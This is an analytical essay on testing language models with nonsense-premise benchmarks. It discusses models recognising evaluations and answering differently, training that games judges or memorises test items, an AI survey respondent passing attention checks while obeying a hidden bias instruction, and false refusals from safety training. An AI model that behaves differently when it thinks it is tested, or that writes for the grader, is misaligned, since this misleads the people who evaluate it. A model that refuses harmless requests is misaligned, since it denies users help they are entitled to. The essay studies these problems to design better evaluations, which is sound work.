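Needham, Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets for *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They asked models to tell which came from tests and which from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance, and a small group of humans had 0.92. Developers have released several generations of models since then, so current models can probably do better.

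A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted. Similarly, in PhantomBench, Gemini 3.6 Flash often explained invented terms that it would have doubted if asked whether they existed. Even a model that recognises a BullshitBench question as artificial might answer it exactly as it would if a manager had asked it.

Personality questionnaires provide some evidence that being tested changes models' answers. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Display Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Big Five Personality Surveys*, varied how many questionnaire items a model saw at once. When models saw more items, which makes the test easier to recognise, they described themselves more favourably, for example as more extraverted and less neurotic. GPT-4's scores shifted by 1.2 standard deviations of human scores, enough to move an average person past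 88% of the population.

This shift is far larger than the effects Kung and colleagues found in people, though the two are not directly comparable. Salecha and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. The shift remained when they reworded the items or put them in random order. It shrank but did not disappear when they reversed items to make agreeing the undesirable answer, so a tendency to agree explains only part of it. Still, besides looking more like a test, a prompt with 20 items is longer than a prompt with one, and it lets the model make its answers consistent with each other. A stronger experiment would keep the number of items the same and vary whether the added ones come from the personality test or are unrelated questions.

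An equivalent test for nonsense prompts would ask the same question in two settings. In one, the model receives only the question about tabs, spaces and customer retention. In the other, the question comes at the end of a realistic exchange about a software team's plans. The tester would also put a matched valid question in each setting. If the model objects to nonsense less often in the realistic exchange, but objects to valid questions just as often, then testing with the bare question overstated its ability to spot nonsense.

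But length could produce the same result, since a model may miss a mistake when it has more text to read. The tester therefore needs a third setting, with an equally long introduction that obviously comes from a test. If the model objects less in the realistic exchange than in the third setting, length does not explain the difference.

The tester may also want to know whether the model recognised the test, but asking during the conversation could change what it does next. Psychologists have this problem when they interrupt people to ask whether their minds are wandering. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* (Kane, Smeekens and colleagues, 2021) reviews three experiments that varied how often people were interrupted. In two, people who were interrupted more often reported less mind-wandering, and in the third the frequency made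 no difference.

With a model, the tester can avoid the problem by recording its reply, then showing the model the same prompt in a new conversation and asking whether the prompt looks like a test. The tester can also search the model's thinking for remarks about being tested. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and Orbis's search for signs of detection has the same limitation.

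### The carry-over experiment

To measure carry-over, a tester needs to ask the same valid question alone, after a neutral question, and after a nonsense prompt. The valid question might be how reindenting every file will affect merge conflicts. The neutral question could be how long a software release cycle usually lasts, and the nonsense prompt could be the one about tabs and customer retention.

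The neutral question is necessary because any earlier exchange might change a reply. For example, the model could start giving shorter answers or assume that the user is a programmer. If a model wrongly objects to 5% of valid questions asked on their own, 7% asked after a neutral question and 12% asked after a nonsense question, only the five-point difference between the last two rates is evidence that nonsense has an effect of its own.

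The tester should also ask a second nonsense question in each condition, to see whether the model gets better at telling nonsense from valid questions or just objects more often to both. The table shows two ways an earlier nonsense prompt could change the replies of a model like B, which objected to 75% of nonsense questions and 5% of valid ones. For simplicity, the neutral question has no effect in this example.

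| Condition | Objects to nonsense | Objects to valid questions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a neutral question | 75% | 5% | 2.32 | 0.49 |
| After nonsense, if more suspicious | 85% | 10% | 2.32 | 0.12 |
| After nonsense, if more careful | 85% | 5% | 2.68 | 0.30 |

The model catches ten more nonsense questions out of 100 in both cases. But in the suspicious case it is no better at distinguishing nonsense questions from legitimate ones, and the extra catches come with twice as many false objections. A benchmark made up entirely of nonsense questions would show the same improvement in both cases.

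The effect could also go the other way. If the model answers the first nonsense question as though it made sense, it may do the same with later ones, because its own reply is now part of the conversation. The tester can check this by writing the first reply instead of letting the model produce it. The written reply would point out the mistake in half of the conversations and accept it in the other half. If the model then objects more often after a correction than after an acceptance, it is following the example of the first reply. Without this control, the two effects could cancel out, and the tester would wrongly conclude that there was no carry-over.

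The later questions should also include trick prompts. If models resemble the people in Hauser and Schwarz's experiments, an earlier trap should help them with the rental car question but make little difference to how they answer an ordinary request for advice. The tester could also put several ordinary exchanges between the nonsense and the later question to see how long any effect lasts.

An odd first question may affect the next reply because it makes the conversation look like a test. To check this, the tester could have the user give an innocent explanation for the nonsense in some conversations, such as having mixed up two sets of notes. If the extra objections in the next reply disappear, they probably arose because the conversation looked like a test. If they remain, the odd question may be affecting the reply more directly.

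The experiment would need about 430 valid questions in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false objections from 5% to 10%, if the conditions used different questions. Fewer would be enough if every condition used the same questions and the model tended to object to the same ones each time.

It is unclear whether anyone has run this experiment on language models with all three conditions. BullshitBench can't show whether being tested changes the answers, because it grades one reply to one question. In the closest survey equivalent, Hauser and his colleagues compared answers to the same questions placed before and after a check, but they did not test a neutral question in place of the check. This matters little for people, who are unlikely to change their approach because of one more routine question. For a model, even a routine question becomes part of the input, so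 without a neutral condition, a tester could mistake the effect of any earlier exchange for a reaction to nonsense.

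## Could a model learn to pass without becoming more careful?

Seeing one catch item can make a person more alert for the next few questions. People who take surveys for a living have seen hundreds, and many have probably learned how to pass them, but it is less clear that they read everything else more carefully. Similarly, a language model whose score on a nonsense benchmark rises after training may have learned to pass the benchmark without becoming more careful with other questions.

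### Practised respondents

Much of the evidence about practice comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people did small tasks for pay. Across 132 academic studies on the site, the busiest 10% of workers had completed 41% of the tasks, so a typical sample included many people with long experience of psychology experiments. Workers also shared information on discussion boards, and even boards that deleted the details of experiments let them warn each other about attention checks.

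In three online experiments published in 2016, MTurk workers passed an instructional manipulation check more often than college students did. Practice may explain this, since a worker who knows that long paragraphs often contain hidden instructions will look for them.

In an earlier experiment, 100 workers took the original Cognitive Reflection Test, which was very common on MTurk, and a version with new problems of the same kind. Workers who had completed more tasks did better on the original problems (a correlation of 0.23) but not on the new ones (0.04). They had apparently seen the original problems before and remembered either the answers or that there was a catch.

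But practised workers may also be more attentive. In the comparison with students, the workers did better even on newly written checks, and a tiny change in a task's wording affected their answers more. In a survey of 300 workers, the busiest were more likely than the rest to work alone and less likely to watch television or chat online while working. Someone who can lose pay over a failed check has a good reason to read instructions, which wouldn't necessarily help with unfamiliar puzzles. Careless workers may also have given up or lost access to tasks, which would make the remaining workers more attentive on average even if nobody learned anything.

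More recent MTurk workers look much worse. Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, gave people 27 pairs of opposite statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". On two other platforms, answers to most pairs had a clear negative correlation, as they should. Among 400 MTurk workers, answers to 26 of the 27 pairs were positively correlated.

Kay then excluded everyone who had answered too fast, given the same answer to more than half of the survey items in a row, or failed at least two of four instructed-response items. This removed 47% of the sample, but 18 pairs still correlated positively. He also surveyed 600 workers who had each completed over 500 tasks and had more than 95% of their work approved. The same screening removed 61% of them, and seven pairs still correlated positively.

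So many people who passed the screening gave similar answers to contradictory statements. An instruction like "Choose strongly disagree for this item" stands out among statements about personality, and a person can obey it and then go back to alternating between "agree" and "strongly agree", which Kay calls "bandlining".

Another possibility is that some workers didn't understand the statements. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research in which apparent bots turned out to be people abroad who spoke little English. This would explain why 27% of workers in Kay's first MTurk sample answered "English" when he asked whether they were a large language model. A person with basic English can follow a simple command but not understand a question about a tendency to "crave chaos".

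### An AI respondent

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent from OpenAI's o4-mini, with invented traits such as age, income and education. It took 20 attention checks 300 times each and made ten mistakes in 6,000 attempts. It never claimed to have visited the moon or been elected president. It also answered reverse-scored items consistently, so Kay's opposite statements would probably not have exposed it either.

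This respondent was attentive in every way a catch item can measure. But researchers use catch items to get considered answers from real people, and the program had no opinions of its own. When Westwood added a sentence telling it never to answer negatively about China, the share of its answers naming China as America's main military rival fell from 86% to 12%. An attention check would not have revealed the change, because the program could process every word of a question and still answer as instructed.

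Westwood also gave the program tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly or writing code in the old programming language FORTRAN, and it declined 97.7% of the time. He had adjusted the program's instructions until it declined tasks of this kind often enough. He did not adjust them for the attention checks, which the program passed anyway.

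Whether many AI respondents are taking real surveys is a separate question. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that passing one survey is much easier than staying on a panel whose owner tracks accounts over time, and that Westwood has not released his code. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected this reply. One of its authors works for the survey-recruitment company Prolific, and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study whose answer is "not yet", and two of that study's authors also work for Prolific. None of this casts much doubt on the finding that a model can pass standard attention checks.

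Training could raise a model's score on a nonsense benchmark in at least four ways without making it more careful. The model could memorise the questions, learn to recognise their style, object more often to questions of any kind, or write the kind of reply that the judges reward.

### Memorising the questions

Gostev published BullshitBench's questions and thousands of graded replies, and the training text of later models may include both. A model could learn to object to the question about tabs and customer retention, much as MTurk workers learned the widget problem, and still accept a new question with the same flaw.

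A model that can search the web may find the benchmark itself, without having memorised the questions. Search can also help a model legitimately. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots with web search often abstain on invented terms, probably because the search finds nothing. But they point out that a search for a rare real term may also find very little, and that many hospitals and security agencies can't let a model search the web.

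There is little direct evidence of memorisation in these tests. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Won't Get Fooled Again*, found that ChatGPT did well on false-premise questions that most other models of the time failed. They couldn't tell why, because OpenAI had not released its training data, which might have included similar questions from users.

One BullshitBench result is weak evidence against memorisation. The chat version of GPT-5.5 pushed back less often on the first edition than on the second. If it had memorised public questions, we would expect the opposite, because the first edition had been public for longer. The evidence is weak because the two editions cover different topics, and it concerns only one model.

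New questions can reveal memorisation if they are as hard as the old ones. The simplest way to ensure this is to write 200 questions at once and publish a random half. If a later model objects to 80% of the published questions and 65% of the withheld ones, the gap is 15 points, with a margin of error of about 12. The random split rules out the explanation that the withheld questions were written later and came out harder.

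*NeoQA* (2025) uses invented facts as well as new questions. A language model writes questions about fictional news events, and each question contains one false premise that is easy to miss. The model must also supply the sentence that the premise contradicts, which serves as the answer key. No model can have learned about these events from older text, but the model being tested has to read about them first. The questions therefore measure how well it checks a premise against a document, while users often ask questions without supplying one.

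Jung and Gonen can produce new invented terms from any list of real ones. Two fluent English speakers rated a sample for plausibility and for how specific the terms sounded, and their ratings of invented terms did not differ significantly from those of rare real ones. The invented events were less convincing because they sounded less specific than real ones. A tester who replaces old items should repeat this kind of check, because a change in the items' difficulty could look like a change in the model.

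### Learning what nonsense looks like

A model might learn to recognise nonsense prompts as a genre. Many of them combine professional jargon with unnecessary precision and ask for a number that nobody would calculate. A model that objects to this combination will do well on new questions by the same writer, but it will also object to genuine questions from an engineer who writes that way.

Kay faced a similar problem when writing bogus items for people. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Out-thinking sub-optimal survey responders*, his items avoid proper nouns, uncommon words, numbers and odd punctuation, any of which could give them away. The statement about being paid biweekly by leprechauns would fail this standard because "leprechauns" is an uncommon word. Kay's alternative is "I am older than my parents", which is impossible but worded like an ordinary questionnaire item.

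*HopRefusalBench* (2026), a test of models that search for information in several steps, has a similar rule. It recommends writing compact false-premise questions, so that they sound like something a normal user would ask.

A set of questions with no distinctive tone can still have only a few kinds of flaw. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) describes how models lose the habit of declining to answer when developers train them by rewarding correct answers. It presents a set of unanswerable maths problems for measuring this loss and teaching models to decline again. The problems have five kinds of flaw: a missing fact, an ambiguous fact, an unrealistic condition, a question about an object the problem never mentions, or no question at all.

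A model trained on these problems could learn to recognize five kinds of flaw without learning to check whether a problem has a solution. A tester could look for this by leaving one kind, such as a negative speed, out of the training. If the model still flags a train that travels at minus 60 miles an hour, it has learned something more general.

Hu and colleagues guarded against models learning only the style of nonsense questions when they made their own dataset. Twenty people wrote 2,365 questions with false premises, then changed each one as little as possible to make it sensible. For example, a request to name software developed by Edison became a request to name software developed by Bill Gates. A model that recognised only the style could not score above 50% at telling the two kinds apart, but the best trained model scored 87%.

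This is good evidence that the model used the meaning of the questions, but it would be stronger if all the pairs were close. The writers turned a question about a tennis match in the 1200s into one about the French Open in 2021, so a model could get this pair right by rejecting questions with old dates. The same twenty people also wrote both the training and test questions, and may have favoured certain kinds of mistake. Testing the model on pairs by new writers would show how much this helped the model.

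### Objecting to everything

If all the training questions are nonsense, a model that always objects gets full marks. Adding sensible questions removes that incentive, but the proportion matters. Suppose a share *m* of the training questions are nonsense and that a missed flaw costs the same as a false objection. The model then does best to object whenever the question it sees is more than

(1 − *m*) / *m*

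times as likely to appear among nonsense questions as among sensible ones. With equal numbers of each, this ratio is 1. If only 1% of users' questions are nonsense, it is 99. A model that keeps the threshold it learned from an even mixture will therefore object far too often in everyday use.

An experiment by Hu and colleagues shows how badly a test with no sensible questions can mislead. They asked a version of GPT-3 to label questions as "tricky" or "true". Without any examples, it correctly labelled 98.5% of the false-premise questions but only about 8% of the sensible ones. With two example pairs in the prompt, the figures were 88% and 63%. This is a large improvement overall, but a benchmark of only false-premise questions would have shown a drop of 11 points.

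They also trained two smaller models to object. MACAW, with 11 billion parameters, was built to answer questions, and OPT, with 2.7 billion, is a general language model. They tried training each model on the question pairs alone and on the pairs mixed with some ordinary science questions. The table shows how often the models objected before and after training. The figures for the sensible twins follow from the published accuracy, since the test had equal numbers of nonsense and sensible questions.

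| Model | False premises | Sensible twins | Ordinary science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACAW before training | 9% | 1% | 0% |
| MACAW, pairs only | 89% | 15% | 13% |
| MACAW, ordinary questions mixed in | 86% | 12% | 1% |
| OPT before training | 5% | 4% | 0% |
| OPT, pairs only | 76% | 25% | 33% |
| OPT, ordinary questions mixed in | 77% | 27% | 4% |

By the measure in the last column, mixing in ordinary questions nearly eliminated false objections. But it made little difference to how often the models objected to the sensible twins, and OPT objected to them slightly more often. The models may have learned to recognise ordinary questions by their style and stop objecting to them. The mixing would have done very little for someone who asked an unusual but good question.

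Still, training did more than lower the models' threshold for objecting. MACAW's d′ between the false-premise questions and their twins rose from 0.9 to 2.3, though the first figure is rough because Hu and colleagues estimated how often the untrained model objected by reading its answers to only 100 pairs.

The training probably got the models to use facts they already had instead of teaching them new ones, which is what one would want from training in carefulness. Before any such training, GPT-3 answered that tiger eggs are larger than chicken eggs, but correctly answered "no" when asked whether tigers lay eggs. In another experiment, 256 pairs were enough to bring the larger models above 70% accuracy, and so few pairs cannot contain much of the knowledge needed to reject hundreds of different premises.

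The training also affected the ordinary questions that MACAW still answered. Its score on ordinary questions, which measures how many words its answers share with the expected ones, fell from 55 to 32. If the model had scored zero on every question it now objected to and answered the rest as before, the score would have fallen only to about 48. Its remaining answers were therefore worse, or at least worded differently. Mixing ordinary questions into the training brought the score back up to 49.

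Safety training has a similar side effect. It teaches models to refuse harmful requests, but they sometimes refuse harmless ones too. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) measured these false refusals in models told to answer as people of various backgrounds. Newer Llama and Qwen models refused less than older ones, but Google's Gemma 2 models refused more than their predecessors. The medium-sized Gemma 2 refused 13% of the time when judging offensiveness and 8% when judging politeness. A developer's next model therefore won't necessarily make fewer false refusals.

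A developer might also miss the problem in its usual tests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) changed the form of the refusals in safety training to reduce false refusals, for instance by moving the statement of refusal or training only on the reasons for it. These changes made a negligible difference to the models' scores on standard benchmarks. That is reassuring about side effects, but it also suggests that stable benchmark scores are no evidence that a model has kept its false refusals down.

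A developer should check for a growing habit of objecting by asking the same valid questions before and after training. Hu and colleagues' results show why the questions should include both matched and ordinary ones. The ordinary questions show how often a typical user will get a false objection, and the matched ones show whether the model can recognise a sensible question that looks like nonsense.

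### Writing for the judge

Because the instructions for BullshitBench's judges are public, a developer could use similar judges to reward a model in training. The model might learn to earn that reward by beginning its reply to any doubtful question with a firm statement that the premise is flawed, without identifying the flaw or changing the advice that follows.

Suppose half of a model's replies deserve to pass, and the judge passes all of those and one in ten of the rest. The model scores 55%. If training then changes the wording of the bad replies so that the judge passes six in ten of them, the score rises to 80%, even though still only half of the replies deserve to pass.

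A model could learn to pass nonsense questions without becoming more careful, though it is unclear how often this happens. Jung and Gonen's judge assesses only whether a reply abstains, so an abstaining reply passes even if it also contains false information, as some of those they checked by hand did. Rewarding a model based on this judge would not discourage it from including false information.

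Jung and Gonen also describe what they call silent substitution, in which a model replaces an invented term with a similar real one and explains that instead. A model asked about "deathinducing excitation" might describe the real "death-inducing signaling complex" without mentioning the change. A user, or a judge who doesn't know the subject, could easily miss the switch.

The best check is to give human readers replies from before and after training and ask what they now believe about the premise. The readers in *Pushback in a Haystack* often kept a false belief after reading a reply that contained some pushback. If the judge's score rises by 25 points but readers of the new replies are no better informed, the model has learned to score well with the judge. Experts who don't know which version of the model wrote each reply could also mark whether it identifies the mistake.

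Checking the judge's grades against human grades before training is not enough, because training can produce previously rare kinds of reply, and the judge may be much worse at grading those.

### What real improvement would look like

The table shows how each kind of change would affect the share of replies that the judge marks as pushback. It assumes that training has only one effect at a time, though Hu and colleagues' results suggest that this is unusual.

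| Effect of training | Published nonsense | New nonsense, same style | New nonsense, plain style | Matched valid questions | Ordinary valid questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorises questions | rises | no change | no change | no change | no change |
| Recognises the style | rises | rises | no change | rises | no change |
| Objects to everything | rises | rises | rises | rises | rises |
| Writes for the judge | rises | rises | rises | no change | no change |
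| Checks questions better | rises | rises | rises | no change or falls | no change or falls |

A model that words its answers to satisfy the judge can produce the same results as one that checks questions more carefully, so the developer also needs evidence from human readers. The evidence of real improvement would be convincing if the model pushed back more often on new nonsense questions in several styles, did not object more often to sensible questions, and led more readers to reject the false premise. The developer would have to compare the same model before and after the training, because successive products differ in many other ways.

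Hu and colleagues published much of this for MACAW and OPT, though without human readers or questions by new writers. It is unclear whether any laboratory has published the equivalent for a current leading model. BullshitBench covers many successive models, but it has no valid questions, so a rise in its scores is consistent with every row of the table.

Researchers who can examine a model's internal activity can also look for evidence there. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), whom Jung and Gonen cite, found patterns of activity that distinguish names a model has information about from names it doesn't. By strengthening or weakening these patterns, they could make the model refuse to answer questions about the first kind of name or make up facts about the second. They found the patterns in a model before it was trained as a chatbot, but the patterns also affected the chatbot's refusals.

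A tester could measure such a signal before and after training. If the signal separates invented names from rare real ones more accurately after training, the model has become better at detecting invented names. If the signal stays the same but the model abstains more, the model is probably just acting on the signal more readily. This test would not work for most BullshitBench questions, because a model can be familiar with both indentation and customer retention and still fail to notice that one doesn't affect the other.

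### Hidden and rotating questions

Survey researchers can make practice less useful to respondents by changing their catch items. Kay's scales belong to an online repository of more than 660 items that any researcher can choose from. Some are statements that hardly anyone should agree with, and others are ones that nearly everyone should agree with, such as "I can remember the names of most of my close family members". A respondent who has learned to disagree with anything that looks like a catch item will fail the second kind.

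Suppose a worker remembers 66 of the 660 items and a survey uses four chosen at random. The chance that he recognises all four is about one in 11,000. He still has about one chance in three of recognising at least one, which may be enough to put him on guard.

Rotating the items protects a survey because workers' memory is limited. But anyone can open the repository, so a developer could train a model on all 660 items, and rotating them would then achieve nothing. Model testers need questions that are not public.

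When a tester sends a secret question to a company's model, the company also receives it and could keep it for training. The tester can ask the company to agree not to, or treat every question as public once a company's model has answered it. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the answer key. Ashita Orbis could challenge BullshitBench's grading only because Gostev had published the replies and grades.

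A reasonable compromise is to keep a stock of secret questions, use some in each round, and then publish those with all the replies and grades. With 400 questions and 100 in each round, the stock would last four rounds. Critics would have to wait a few months before they could examine the answer key. The main obstacle is paying experts to check 100 new questions for every round.

New questions may also be harder or easier than old ones. To measure this, the tester can run the same few open-weight models in every round, since anyone can download their files and keep them unchanged. If an unchanged model's score falls from 60% to 50%, the new questions are probably harder. A developer whose newest model at the time scored 60% in both rounds may then have made real progress.

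Invented terms are much easier to replace, and Jung and Gonen plan to release the program that makes theirs. Testers could then use new terms every time. But developers could run the same program to produce training material, and a model might learn to spot words that look like halves of other words joined together. Keeping the terms secret would not prevent this. Testers would need to change the method of inventing terms from time to time and include rare real terms that look just as odd as "entermolecule".
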